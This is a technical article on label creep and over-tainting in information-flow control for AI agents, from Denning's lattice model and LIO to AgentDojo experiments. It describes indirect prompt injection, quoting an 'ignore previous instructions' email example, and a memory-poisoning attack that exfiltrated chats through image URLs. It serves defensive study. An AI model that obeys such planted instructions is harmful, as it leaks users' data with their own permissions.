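# Label creep and over-tainting in AI agents with information-flow control

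## How labels and policies restrict an agent

Label creep is the build-up of restrictive security labels in a computer system as it runs. It affects systems that use information-flow control, a set of techniques that attach a label such as "secret" or "untrusted" to each piece of data, pass the label on to anything derived from it, and check the labels before the data can leave the system or trigger something important. A typical aim, given in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003), is to prevent an attacker who observes a system's output from inferring its secret inputs. From about 2024, researchers began applying these decades-old techniques to AI agents, where labels spread easily. An agent that has read one email from a stranger may lose permission to send a message, even if the email was innocent and unrelated to the message.

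### The agent loop and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that read a mailbox, search the web, book a hotel or pay a bill. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, the agent loop. A program gives the model the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with either text for the user or a request to call a tool with specific arguments. If it requests a call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer. The part of the agent that chooses the next tool call, usually the model, is called the planner.

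The surrounding program executes the tool calls, so it can also refuse them, and information-flow control depends on this. The design is vulnerable because tool results appear in the same text as the user's instructions. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in an email, a document or a web page and wait for an agent to read them, which is called indirect prompt injection. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One email contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. An agent that obeys it leaks the user's mail with the user's own permissions.

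Developers can train models to resist such text or run classifiers to detect it, but both measures only make a successful attack less likely. Many products therefore ask a person to approve every consequential action, meaning a tool call with significant effects, such as making a payment or sending a message. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about prototypes for its coding and business assistants, argues that this approach scales poorly, makes people less vigilant and removes the autonomy that made the agent useful. Labels are meant to let most of these actions proceed without a person's approval while still blocking the dangerous ones.

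### Labels and the join

A label records either who may read a piece of data (confidentiality) or whether its source is trusted (integrity). Labels have an order, written ⊑. If a ⊑ b, then b is at least as restrictive as a, and data may flow from a to b but not back. The order is partial, so for some pairs of labels neither is more restrictive than the other. The join of two labels, a ⊔ b, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them, and data derived from several inputs gets the join of their labels. A set of labels with such an order and join forms a lattice (strictly a join semi-lattice, since agents have no use for the opposite operation). Costa and colleagues use these:

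| Lattice | Labels | Order | Result of a join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | T (trusted), U (untrusted) | T ⊑ U | U if any input is U |
| Confidentiality | L (public), H (secret) | L ⊑ H | H if any input is H |
| Permitted readers | sets of people | S ⊑ R when S contains R | the intersection of the sets |
| Product | pairs (integrity, confidentiality) | both parts must be in order | join each part separately |

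It may look odd that untrusted data sits above trusted data. The order measures restriction, and an agent may do less with untrusted data.

In the product of the two-point lattices, the lowest label is (T, L) and the highest is (U, H). The labels (T, H) and (U, L) lie between them and are not comparable. Their join is (U, H), so combined data can be more restricted than any of its sources. In Microsoft's coding example, a stranger opens an issue in a public repository and asks for information from a private one. The issue is labeled (U, L) and the private code is labeled (T, H). Neither is dangerous alone, but an agent that has read both has the stranger's instructions and the private code in the same conversation. The agent's label is then (U, H), and a policy can forbid any agent with that label from posting in public.

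Labels that list permitted readers are more precise than "public" and "secret". If Alex's inbox holds one email that only Alex and Priya may read and another that only Alex and Marco may read, text derived from both has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. A label with fewer readers is more restrictive, and further joins can remove readers but never add them.

Some papers reverse the ordering. *APPA* (2026), for instance, orders trust from suspicious up to trusted and combines labels with a meet instead of a join. Either way, the combined label keeps only the readers that both labels allow and the lower of their two trust levels.

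### The loop with labels

Costa and colleagues add labels to the agent loop. In their basic version, described here, the planner reads every tool result in full.

1. The system prompt and the user's request start with the lowest label, trusted and public, unless the developer chooses another.
2. Next to the conversation the program keeps a context label, the join of the labels of everything the planner has read so far.
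3. When the model replies, the reply gets the context label. If the reply is a tool call, the choice of tool and each argument inherit that label too.
4. Before running the call, the program compares these labels with the policy for that tool. If the call breaks the policy, the program refuses it.
5. If the call passes, the tool runs. Its result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and all stored data that the tool may have read. Anything the tool may have written to storage gets the same label.
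6. The program appends the result to the conversation and joins its label into the context label. Then it queries the model again.

Step 3 makes the pessimistic assumption that every part of a conversation shaped the model's reply, because nobody can say exactly which parts did. Step 5 prevents an attacker's text from losing its label by passing through a saved file. When a call is refused, the published algorithm aborts. In the experiments, the program instead reported the refusal to the planner as a tool result, so that the planner could try something else. Microsoft's version can also ask a person whether to allow the call.

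None of these six steps lowers the context label. In the email example, the conversation starts as trusted, and the call that reads the mailbox passes. The emails come back with the label U, so the context becomes untrusted. The model's next request then carries the integrity label U, whether it is to send the top email to the attacker or to send the summary to the manager, as the user asked.

### Two policies

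The policy determines what the program refuses in step 4. Costa and colleagues build theirs from two rules, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls "trusted action" and "permitted flow".

The trusted-action rule permits a consequential action only if the agent chose it in a trusted context. In the strict form, the join of the labels on the tool choice and all arguments must have integrity T. The permitted-flow rule applies to tools that send data out. If S is the set of permitted readers of the data and R is the set of recipients, the call is allowed only if S ⊑ R, meaning every recipient is a permitted reader.

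The permitted-flow rule alone does not stop prompt injection, but it limits an attacker to making the agent send data to people who were already allowed to see it. The trusted-action rule alone lets an agent send data to someone outside the reader set, as long as no untrusted text was in the context when the agent decided to send it. The release then presumably reflects what the user wanted. Researchers call this robust declassification.

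In their experiments, Costa and colleagues let a tool that sends email or chat messages run if it satisfied either rule. Payments, hotel bookings and password changes had to satisfy the trusted-action rule, which was checked for the choice of tool but not for its arguments. Adding participants to a calendar event had to satisfy both rules. Since the context is already untrusted, the summary can be emailed to the manager only if the reader sets allow it. If the planner has read even one email on which the manager was not copied, the manager is no longer a permitted reader of the summary, and the program refuses to send it. The same test blocks the attacker's request, which is the policy's purpose.

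Both rules track explicit flows, in which an agent copies or transforms data into an output. An implicit flow reveals information through the agent's choice of action. If an agent visits a website only when a secret document mentions a merger, the website's owner can learn about the merger from the visit, even though the agent sent none of the document's text. Costa and colleagues guarantee only that no forbidden explicit flows occur, a property called explicit secrecy, because they judge that also blocking implicit flows would prevent most useful behaviour once an agent has read anything secret. *SPA* (2026) is stricter and gives every step inside a branch or loop the label of the data that decided whether the step would run.

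Joins never lower a label, so lowering one requires a deliberate exception. Endorsement relabels untrusted data as trusted, and declassification relabels secret data so that more people may read it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that agents need both, because a legitimate task may require an agent to follow outside documentation or release selected sensitive information.

### Label creep, over-tainting and harmless flow

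Taint is a label that passes from a source to data derived from it. Complaints about too much taint tend to mix up three things.

Label creep is the accumulation of labels in a system. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) describes it as labels that only ever rise, spread through a system and progressively limit its usefulness. The term applies even when every label is correct, as when an agent reads fifty confidential files and uses all of them.

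Over-tainting is an error in a single label. The term comes from the analysis of ordinary programs. *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, by Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, calls a value overtainted if the analysis marks it as tainted although it does not derive from a tainted source. The opposite error, missing a real flow, is undertainting. If a program reads x from a tainted source and computes y = 5 + x, the analysis should taint y but not a constant elsewhere in the program.

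In a harmless flow, the data influenced the result and the label is correct, but no damage would have followed. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a ten-item to-do list in a benign email, which is labelled untrusted, as emails from outside usually are. The user wants the agent to do what the list says, so the untrusted data is supposed to influence the agent's actions. The trusted-action rule still stops the agent from carrying out any consequential item on the list.

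Suppose Alex's agent reads Priya's confidential sales figures and then drafts a reply to Marco about lunch. If Priya's email had no effect on the reply, labeling the reply {Alex} is over-tainting. But if the reply proposes Friday because Priya's email mentions a meeting on Thursday, it carries information from Priya to Marco. Labels can't determine whether that matters, because it depends on Alex's office. The program refuses to send either reply unless Alex approves it. Better tracking of influence could let the first reply through without any loss of security. Even perfect tracking would still block the second, unless someone decided to declassify the information or the policy were looser.

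*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) measured over-tainting in FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues built on the labelled loop. FIDES can keep tool results in hidden variables and pass them on without reading them. The test used TaintBench, a benchmark that records whether information really propagated from source to output in each scenario. FIDES produced 106 false positives, mostly because it treats a path from a source to an output as strong evidence that information flowed along it. This caution is intended in a system meant to guarantee security, so the false positives are better read as a consequence of the design than as a defect in the code. FIDES also under-tainted, missing 92 real flows, some of them across sessions or through the choice of action.

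### AgentDojo

Much of the evidence on how labels limit what an agent can do comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four environments: a bank, a travel agency, the chat program Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. Across these environments there are 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments or paying a bill described in a file. There are also injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark plants instructions for these in data that the agent will read. The first version had 27 injection tasks, and pairing each with every user task in the same environment gave 629 security cases. Costa and colleagues used a version with the same 97 user tasks but 36 injection tasks. Fixed checks on the environment's final state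 and the agent's output, rather than a second language model, determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded.

The labelled loop worked as intended on this benchmark. Using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and an attack that names the tools to call, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against the basic planner without policies and none with policies. They reached zero after checking the remaining cases by hand and excluding those in which the program had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the injection changed only the wording of an answer. The last exclusion reflects a limit of the defence, since an attacker can still get an agent to recommend a particular hotel.

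AgentDojo has no labels, so researchers have to add them, and how they do this affects every later figure on lost utility. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any injection task targets it. If one injection is in the body of an email, the bodies of all emails count as untrusted, including those from the user's coworkers. This gives a clear baseline, but ordinary tasks then constantly involve harmless flows of untrusted data. For example, to pay a bill in a file, the basic planner has to read the file, and the policy then forbids it to pay. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, puts more weight on such situations. According to *StepGuard* (2026), its tasks involve longer workflows, plans that change along the way, and third-party instructions that the agent is right to follow.

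## Label creep in ordinary programs and operating systems

Operating systems had label creep decades before AI agents did. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system from 1969, gave each running program a security class, raised it when needed to cover each file the program opened, and never lowered it. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) compared ADEPT-50 with several similar systems and worked out the lattice of classes, and the join operation for combining them, that agent researchers still use.

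Denning derived the join from the requirement that a policy be consistent. If a policy allowed c := a + b but forbade c := a, a program could evade the ban by setting b to zero. The label of the sum must therefore be at least as restrictive as the labels of both a and b. It need not be more restrictive, because if a and b may each flow to the same place, a program can already combine them there. A less restrictive join therefore cannot fix label creep. The remedies in this older research either join fewer labels or deliberately release data.

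### Why the label stays up

Lowering a program's label once the program has finished with a secret is not always safe. Fenton's Data Mark Machine, an abstract computer from the early 1970s, raised the label of a process when the process entered a branch that depended on secret data, and restored the old label at the end of the branch. Fenton proved this safe for variables with fixed labels, but it fails if a variable's label changes with its contents. Denning reproduces a short program by Fenton that shows how. In the program, the variable a is secret, and the constants true and false are public.

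| Line | If a is true | If a is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. b := false; c := false | b and c are false, both public | b and c are false, both public |
| 2. if not a then c := true | no assignment; c stays false and public | c becomes true and secret |
| 3. if not c then b := true | b becomes true and stays public | no assignment; b stays false and public |

At the end, b always equals a, and b's label is always public. When a is true, line 2 assigns nothing, so the machine does not raise the label of c. But the missing assignment also reveals something about a, so this is an implicit flow. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies the same gap in CaMeL, an agent defence in which a language model writes a program and a label-tracking interpreter runs it. In the paper's example, the program leaks whether a customer's account balance exceeds a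 threshold.

A tracker that only watches a program run can close the gap by never lowering the process label. After line 2, everything the process reads counts as secret, including b. Sabelfeld and Myers explain that lowering the label at any point, even on return from a procedure, could cause this kind of leak. The label can therefore only rise, an effect they call label creep. Labels on stored data also creep, because a variable given a new value keeps the more restrictive of its old and new labels. Sabelfeld and Myers considered purely run-time labelling too restrictive to be generally useful.

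Later systems call this arrangement a floating label. A process may read secret data, and its label then floats up to cover everything it has read. From then on it can write only to places with labels at least as restrictive, so a process that has read a secret file can no longer write to a public one. Some labels, including those of most users, have to stay fixed. Otherwise, as Denning remarks, an unclassified user could gain a higher clearance by opening top-secret data.

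### Checking a program before it runs

A compiler can avoid much of this creep because it analyzes the branches that a program does not take. Dorothy and Peter Denning developed the idea in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977). In the version Dorothy Denning outlined a year earlier, the programmer declares a label for every variable. For each conditional statement, the compiler finds all the variables that any branch could assign and checks that the condition's label may flow to each of them.

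In Fenton's program, whether line 2 assigns to c depends on a, so c must be secret. Whether line 3 assigns to b depends on c, so b must be secret too. If the programmer has declared b public, the compiler rejects the program before it can leak anything.

If a program passes a static check, the label can safely be lowered after each conditional statement. The next statement runs whichever branch the program took, so reaching it reveals nothing about the condition. Sabelfeld and Myers say static checking has this advantage because confidentiality depends on all the ways a program could run. The usual formal goal, noninterference, requires that changing the secret inputs never change the public outputs. A monitor that watches a single run cannot compare it with the others, so it has to treat any possible leak as a real one.

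Checking in advance also prevents a leak that run-time refusals create. Denning describes a program that reveals a secret number x by deliberately breaking the policy x times, so that anyone who can see the record of aborted operations can count them. Garby and colleagues report a similar, more recent leak in CaMeL, whose interpreter runs inside an ordinary, untracked retry loop. Whether the policy blocks an attempt depends on the secret, so an attacker can extract the whole secret one bit at a time by retrying.

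Static checking also produces false alarms. No procedure can decide for every program whether it is secure, so a checker that catches all leaks must also reject some harmless programs. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a program that makes a public variable depend on a secret, then immediately overwrites the variable with a constant. The program leaks nothing, but a typical checker rejects it.

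### Containing the rise in LIO

Programmers often cannot settle every label in advance. For example, a web application gains and loses users while it runs, and its users may set the policies. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*, by Stefan, Russo and colleagues, addresses this problem with LIO, a run-time system. LIO is a library for Haskell, a programming language whose types show which code can affect the outside world. The paper's main example is λChair, a website for reviewing conference papers.

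LIO gives each computation a floating label, called the current label, which corresponds to an agent's context label. A program can also hold a labelled value and inspect its label without reading the value itself. If the program reads the value, LIO joins the value's label into the current label.

Suppose the λChair database holds one paper by Alice and one by Bob, and Alice asks for a list of her submissions. If the program opens both papers to check who wrote them, its label becomes the join of the papers' labels, and it can no longer send anything to Alice's browser. Stefan and colleagues avoid this by first comparing each paper's label with the browser's label, then opening only the papers that Alice may read.

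Sealed values don't help when the program has to work on their contents. LIO's toLabeled operation handles this case by running a sub-computation under its own current label, then restoring the outer label and returning the result sealed. Stefan and colleagues give the example of an author who changes only a paper's abstract. The program has to open the stored paper to merge in the new abstract, although it shows none of the paper to anyone. Let P be the paper's label, and suppose the program starts with a public label and finishes by writing a line to a public log.

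| Step | Current label without toLabeled | Current label with toLabeled |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the stored paper, still sealed | public | public |
| 2. Open the paper | P | P inside the sub-computation |
| 3. Merge in the new abstract | P | P inside the sub-computation |
| 4. Save the merged paper under label P | P; LIO allows the write | public; LIO allows the write |
| 5. Write "update finished" to the public log | P; LIO refuses the write | public; LIO allows the write |

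Both versions move the same data. The second succeeds because the outer program handles the merged paper only in sealed form, so the log line cannot contain any of it.

The programmer has to give toLabeled an upper bound for the result's label before the sub-computation starts. The current label must not exceed this bound when the sub-computation starts or when it ends. An early version of LIO instead gave the result whatever label the sub-computation ended with. That design would leak secrets if programs could read labels freely. A sub-computation could read a secret bit and raise its label to "top secret" only if the bit was true, and the outer program could then learn the bit from the result's label without reading the result. The early version prevented this by raising the current label whenever a program inspected a label, which brought back some of the creep. Stefan and colleagues found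 while building applications that free inspection of labels was worth the burden of choosing bounds in advance.

A malicious merging function could still leak some information. It could run forever if the paper has a certain author, so that the missing log line reveals the author, or it could delay its response by an amount that depends on the paper's contents. LIO's formal guarantee covers neither channel, but a second mechanism, clearance, limits both.

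Clearance is a cap on the current label. If opening a value would push the current label above the clearance, LIO raises an error instead of opening it. The program can catch the error and continue with its label unchanged. With an uncapped floating label, the problem would appear only when a later write failed. In λChair, setting the clearance to the label of the user's browser stops a malicious merging function from opening a competitor's paper, so the function cannot leak the paper's contents through timing or an endless loop. However, the program cannot use anything above the cap, even for harmless work.

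Clearance also protects against deliberate label creep. An untrusted library can disable the program that calls it by raising the current label so high that the program can no longer make any useful writes. Stefan and colleagues counter this by running the library inside toLabeled with a lowered clearance. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) reuses LIO unchanged for AI agents that act by writing Haskell programs. In other agent designs, a separate sub-agent can serve as the compartment.

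### One label per process or one per value

Operating systems with information-flow control, such as HiStar and Flume, track coarsely, with one label for everything in a process. This is simpler to build than fine tracking, which attaches a label to every value, and programmers don't have to label data they don't care about. But a single secret raises the label of everything else in the process. With fine tracking, a program can hold secret and public values side by side and combine only the labels of the values it combines. However, fine tracking usually requires a new or modified programming language and gives programmers more labels to understand. LIO is coarse by default and allows fine labels where a programmer wants them.

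Coarse-grained tracking can be as precise as fine-grained tracking, as Vassena, Russo and colleagues (2019) proved in *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back*. They defined a fine-grained language and a coarse-grained one, both with labels computed at run time, and a translation in each direction. They used the proof assistant Agda to verify that the translations preserve what programs do. They also derived each language's noninterference guarantee from the other's.

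The result applies to programs after translation. Label creep will still occur when a coarse system runs an existing program that reads everything into one process. To get the precision of fine tracking, someone has to divide the program into smaller computations, much as the λChair programmer did with toLabeled, and this division matters more than the number of labels.

### Taint that spreads through pointers

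Fine-grained tracking can also mark too much data as tainted, as researchers found when they applied it to machine code to detect attacks and spyware. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley (2010) discuss a simple case. Programs often clear a processor register by combining it with itself using "exclusive or", which gives zero whatever the register held. If the register was tainted, an analysis that only propagates taint from inputs to outputs marks this zero as tainted too. The analysis can correct this by recognising the instruction and removing the taint.

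Pointers, which are values that hold memory addresses, are harder to handle. When a program loads a value from a tainted address, the designer of the analysis must choose whether to taint the value. For example, a keyboard driver may use the code of each key as an index into a table of characters. The table contains only constants, so an analysis that ignores the taint of addresses leaves the typed characters untainted. An analysis that taints everything loaded through a tainted address does taint the typed characters, but it may also taint other pointers. Those pointers then taint whatever the program loads through them, and so on.

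Slowinska and Bos showed in *Pointless Tainting?* (2009) that taint can reach the registers a processor uses to find the stack, the area of memory that holds a program's local variables. From then on, the analysis taints nearly every local variable the program reads. They concluded that pointer tainting is unsuitable for automatically detecting keyloggers and similar spyware. The refinements they examined mostly left many false alarms or made the technique miss attacks.

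Schwartz and colleagues give a milder example in tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic and uses the first byte of a packet to pick a display routine from a table. If an analysis propagates taint through addresses and forbids jumps to tainted locations, which are a common sign of an attack, it will raise an alarm on practically every useful run. The label is defensible because the packet does influence which routine runs. But the sender can only choose among routines that the programmers put in the table, and the label does not record this limit.

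### Releasing data on purpose

Harmless flows need declassification, since better tracking does not help with them. Older systems left declassification to a component that everyone had to trust. In *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000), Myers and Liskov instead let each owner of data relax the restrictions that owner had imposed. A decentralized label is a set of policies, each naming an owner and the readers that owner permits. A person may read the data only if every policy permits it. The join of two labels is the union of their policies.

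Text that Alex's agent derives from Priya's email and Marco's email would have the label {Priya: Alex, Priya; Marco: Alex, Marco}. Only Alex appears in both policies, so only Alex may read the text. A plain list of readers, {Alex}, would allow the same access but would not record who imposed which limit. The decentralized label shows that Priya's policy prevents Marco from reading the text. If Priya adds Marco to that policy, Marco may read the text, and Marco's policy does not change.

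Under Myers and Liskov's general rule, a process that acts for certain owners may change the label L₁ to L₂ if L₁ ⊑ L₂ ⊔ L_A, where ⊔ is the join and L_A contains one policy with no readers for each of those owners. Nothing is more restrictive than a policy with no readers, so L_A covers everything those owners required. L₂ must still enforce everyone else's policies.

The main example is a tax program called WebTax. Bob supplies tax data with the label {Bob: Bob}. The firm behind the program, Preparer, supplies a secret database with the label {Preparer: Preparer}. Anything WebTax computes from the two carries both policies, so nobody may read it, not even Bob. WebTax can still compute with the data, because doing so releases nothing as long as every result keeps both policies. At the end, a small routine with Preparer's authority removes Preparer's policy from the finished form, which leaves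 {Bob: Bob}, so Bob can read it. The rest of WebTax lacks that authority, so a bug there cannot release the database.

*Dimensions and Principles of Declassification* (Sabelfeld and Sands, 2005) classifies such releases by what is released, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. Controlling one of these does not control the others. WebTax determines who may release the form and where in the program that happens, but its labels don't limit what the form reveals. Bob could learn about the database by requesting many forms and comparing them. Myers and Liskov suggest charging more for each form than the information in it is worth, which is a safeguard outside the label system. A rule about when to release could hold the form back until Bob has paid.

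An attacker may also try to misuse a legitimate release. Zdancewic and Myers (2001) proposed robust declassification, which requires that an attacker who can interfere with a program learn no more than one who only watches it. If a stranger could choose what WebTax's release routine handles, the routine might give away the database even with the proper authority and in the proper place. Agents face the same danger when an injected instruction determines which document is released. The trusted-action rule is meant to prevent this.

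### Code that can be inspected

Many of these techniques assume that a compiler, an analysis tool or a person can inspect the code that computes each output. A compiler can lower a label after a branch because it can list every variable that the branch might assign. Fine-grained tracking can leave a constant untainted because y = 5 + x shows which variable y depends on. Preparer can trust a release routine with its database because the routine is short enough to check.

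The assumption fails for language models. A model computes each reply from the whole conversation using the same learned weights, so its code doesn't show which message a particular word of the reply depends on. If an agent proposes a meeting on Friday, you can't tell from the code whether the day came from the user's calendar or from a stranger's email. Garby and colleagues therefore give the conversation a single label, much like the context label, in their programming language for agents, which has machine-checked security proofs. Programs in this language can still copy a conversation or start an empty one. Like toLabeled and clearance, these operations control what enters and leaves a computation, so they work without information about what the model does in between.

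## Why one tool result can taint a whole conversation

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes each token from all the earlier ones, so any input token may influence any output token, as Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) observe in *GIF*.

In a transformer, the usual model design, information moves from one position in the text to another only through attention, which sets how much each position draws on each earlier one. These amounts are rarely zero, and *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that an input with only a small amount of attention can still decide the output. Giving a reply a lower label than some part of its context would therefore be a guess, so the labelled loop gives each reply the label of the whole context.

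Researchers have several names for the result. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses "label explosion" for when every piece of data is labelled as "everything" and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Štorek and colleagues call it "taint explosion". Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, keep the older term, label creep, and describe it as running through an agent's entire history. "Explosion" fits the amount of labelled data better than the label itself, which can rise only a limited number of times.

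### A context label that never falls

In the basic planner of Costa and colleagues, each new message with label m changes the context label from ℓ to ℓ ⊔ m. The model also reads the tool descriptions, so their label is joined into the label of its reply. Costa and colleagues treat these descriptions as trusted and public, which leaves the reply's label unchanged. Descriptions from an untrusted supplier would taint the conversation before the first tool call.

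Since a join never lowers a label, a trusted, public message leaves ℓ where it was, and any other message either leaves it there or raises it. After n messages the label is

ℓₙ = ℓ₀ ⊔ m₁ ⊔ m₂ ⊔ … ⊔ mₙ

The order of the messages doesn't change ℓₙ, and neither does reading the same source twice. But order does affect which calls the agent can make along the way.

This rule also affects trustworthy sources, because a tool result inherits the label of the call that produced it. If an agent reads a stranger's email and then queries a trusted company database, the answer is labeled untrusted, because the stranger may have influenced which record the agent asked for. The rule affects the user's own requests too. Suppose Alex types "pay Marco 20 euros" after the agent has read that email. Alex's message is trusted, but the model reads it together with the email, so the payment request carries the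 label U and the trusted-action rule forbids it.

The label eventually stops rising. *APPA* states in a proposition named "Collapse" that permissions can shrink only finitely many times, after which further reads change nothing. Each rise must remove at least one reader or lower the level of trust, so with 20 permitted readers and two trust levels, the label can rise at most 21 times. Integrity can drop only once, on the first untrusted result, which is why Costa and colleagues write that such a result "immediately taints the conversation history".

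### One task in six steps

Suppose Alex asks an agent to send a project report to Nadia, Alex's manager, and schedule a review with her. Some of the project emails come from outside the company, and the senders copied Priya and Nadia on all of them. Alex's address book is trustworthy but private. The policy follows the one Costa and colleagues used in their experiments. A message may go out if it satisfies either the trusted-action rule or the permitted-flow rule, but a calendar invitation must satisfy both. The agent may read and search freely.

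| Step | Label of the new data at its source | Context label afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: Alex's request | (T, everyone) | (T, everyone) | |
| 1. Read the project emails | (U, {Alex, Priya, Nadia}) | (U, {Alex, Priya, Nadia}) | allowed |
| 2. Look up Nadia's address | (T, {Alex}) | (U, {Alex}) | allowed |
| 3. Search the web for the supplier's delivery dates | (U, everyone) | (U, {Alex}) | allowed |
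| 4. Write the summary | none | (U, {Alex}) | allowed; the summary gets the context label |
| 5. Send the summary to Nadia | none | (U, {Alex}) | forbidden: untrusted context, and Nadia is not a permitted reader |
| 6. Invite Nadia to a review | none | (U, {Alex}) | forbidden for the same two reasons |

Step 2 removed Nadia from the set of readers, although the agent learned only her own address from it. If Alex had typed the address into the request, the agent could have skipped the lookup, and the summary would have passed the permitted-flow rule at step 5. The invitation would still have failed, because it also needs a trusted context, and the emails had already made the context untrusted at step 1. The web search added no further restrictions here, but in a task without emails it would have made the context untrusted by itself.

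The invitation might contain nothing from the emails or the web. If Alex had named a date and the agent had sent the invitation as its first action, the same call would have passed both rules. It fails at step 6 because of what the agent read earlier.

A stricter policy would stop the task sooner. A web search sends a query to an outside company, and Costa and colleagues count this as an action that outsiders may be able to observe. If the policy treats the query as outgoing data, the program refuses step 3 because the query was written in a context that only Alex may read.

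### Three documents and one reader

Confidentiality labels can isolate a user even when no attacker is involved. Suppose Alex's agent reads three trusted documents:

| Document | Permitted readers | Readers of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | {Alex, Priya, Marco} | {Alex, Priya, Marco} |
| Staffing plan | {Alex, Marco, Nadia} | {Alex, Marco} |
| Supplier contract | {Alex, Priya, Nadia} | {Alex} |

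Each of Alex's colleagues may read only two of the three documents, and for any two documents, some colleague may read both. No colleague may read all three, so text derived from all three may go only to Alex. If Marco now asks for the budget total, the permitted-flow rule forbids the agent to tell him, even though he may read the budget and the total comes only from it.

Under the looser policy for messages, the agent could still answer Marco, because its context is trusted and satisfying the trusted-action rule is enough. But once a single untrusted email enters the context, the agent can answer him only if he is in the reader set. Confidentiality labels that blocked nothing for the first hour of a conversation can therefore start blocking messages when an integrity label changes.

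This gets worse as the agent reads more documents. If a colleague has a 90% chance of being allowed to read each document, independently of the others, the chance that they are still a permitted reader after n documents is 0.9ⁿ. That is 35% after ten documents and 12% after twenty. Real permissions are less random because teams tend to share folders, so a reader set may stay the same for a long time and then shrink at the first file from another team.

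### Where the spread comes from

Some over-tainting begins before the planner reads anything, when a tool labels its result too coarsely. In an email, for example, mail servers can authenticate the sender's address, and attackers cannot alter some system-generated timestamps, but the body may contain anything. If a tool puts one label on the whole email, the untrusted body makes the address and timestamp untrusted too. Costa and colleagues let tools label each field separately, although in their experiments a record nested inside another still got a single label.

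Finer labels do little for the basic planner, because it reads every part of the result and joins their labels. They help only if something keeps the body out of the planner's context. It is also unclear how finely to divide text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that token boundaries don't show which stretches of text should share a label, and suggests dividing text by message or, for a web agent, by the site each passage came from.

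A second cause is that the join includes the labels of context the model did not use, which is over-tainting in the strict sense. Zhong and colleagues build their system on the observation that a response typically depends on only part of the history, while the context label covers all of it. In the six-step task, an invitation for a date that Alex chose may not depend on the emails, the address book or the web.

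The planner may also read things it doesn't need. In one failed task that Costa and colleagues inspected in AgentDojo's Slack environment, GPT-4o listed the available channels although the user had already named the right one. The list was labeled correctly, but requesting it was a mistake because it lowered the integrity of the context without helping with the task.

An agent can keep its label low by reading less, but its decision sometimes suffers. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user wants the password changed if a transaction looks suspicious. The planner saw the trusted amounts and dates but never opened the untrusted subject lines. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password while its context was still trusted. Costa and colleagues rightly count this as compliant with the policy, but the agent decided without looking at some of the evidence.

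Labels also persist across requests because agents keep their history. A newsletter read in the morning can block an unrelated payment in the afternoon. *SPA* is designed for agents that persist across requests, and it carries the labels of stored values into each new plan. However, the label that governs the choice of steps starts afresh with each request, so an old value restricts only the steps that depend on it. The basic planner cannot make this separation because its whole history has one label.

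Keeping labels across requests is often justified. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's app for Apple computers, in which text in an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by hiding them in the address of an invisible image. A memory that had lost its "untrusted" label would have looked like the user's own preference.

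Deleting the original text doesn't make it safe to lower the label either. Štorek and colleagues warn that intermediate outputs can carry an attacker's influence, or a secret, into later steps after the source has left the immediate context. If a model reads a malicious web page and writes "the supplier wants payment to a new account" in its notes, that note remains after the page is removed.

### How much of the spread is error

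Xu and colleagues measured how often the default attaches a label unnecessarily in a single model call. They studied programs that fill a prompt template with values, such as a question or a retrieved document, and send the prompt to a model. An input "reaches" the output if the output copies or transforms it, or if it determines a decision, a selection, a computed value, the format or a quantity in the output. An input does not reach the output if the model ignores it, cannot use it or refuses to act on it.

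Their main test set covers 2,842 calls in 2,103 families of open-source repositories (a family is a repository and its copies). They ran the prompts on four open models and had three other language models judge whether each input reached the output. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs did not reach it.

The default rule was therefore correct for 86% to 88% of the inputs. Even a perfect tracker would keep most labels at such calls, because the data did influence the output. Avoiding those remaining labels requires deliberately releasing them or keeping restricted data out of the context.

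The figure is somewhat uncertain because it relies on values proposed by a language model. The researchers could not record real values, since each application needs its own keys, services or users, so the model proposed plausible ones from the surrounding code. Three of the researchers judged 95 of 100 such values plausible. When other models proposed new values for a sample, the verdict stayed the same for 96–98% of the inputs. The verdicts of the three judging models also agreed substantially before each model received the others' reasons. These checks make a large error in the figure unlikely for this kind of program.

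Programmers put a value into a template because they want the model to use it, and the calls in this set had fewer than two inputs on average. An agent's history, however, accumulates without anyone choosing what belongs there, and its share of unused inputs could easily be much higher.

### Does this hold for long histories?

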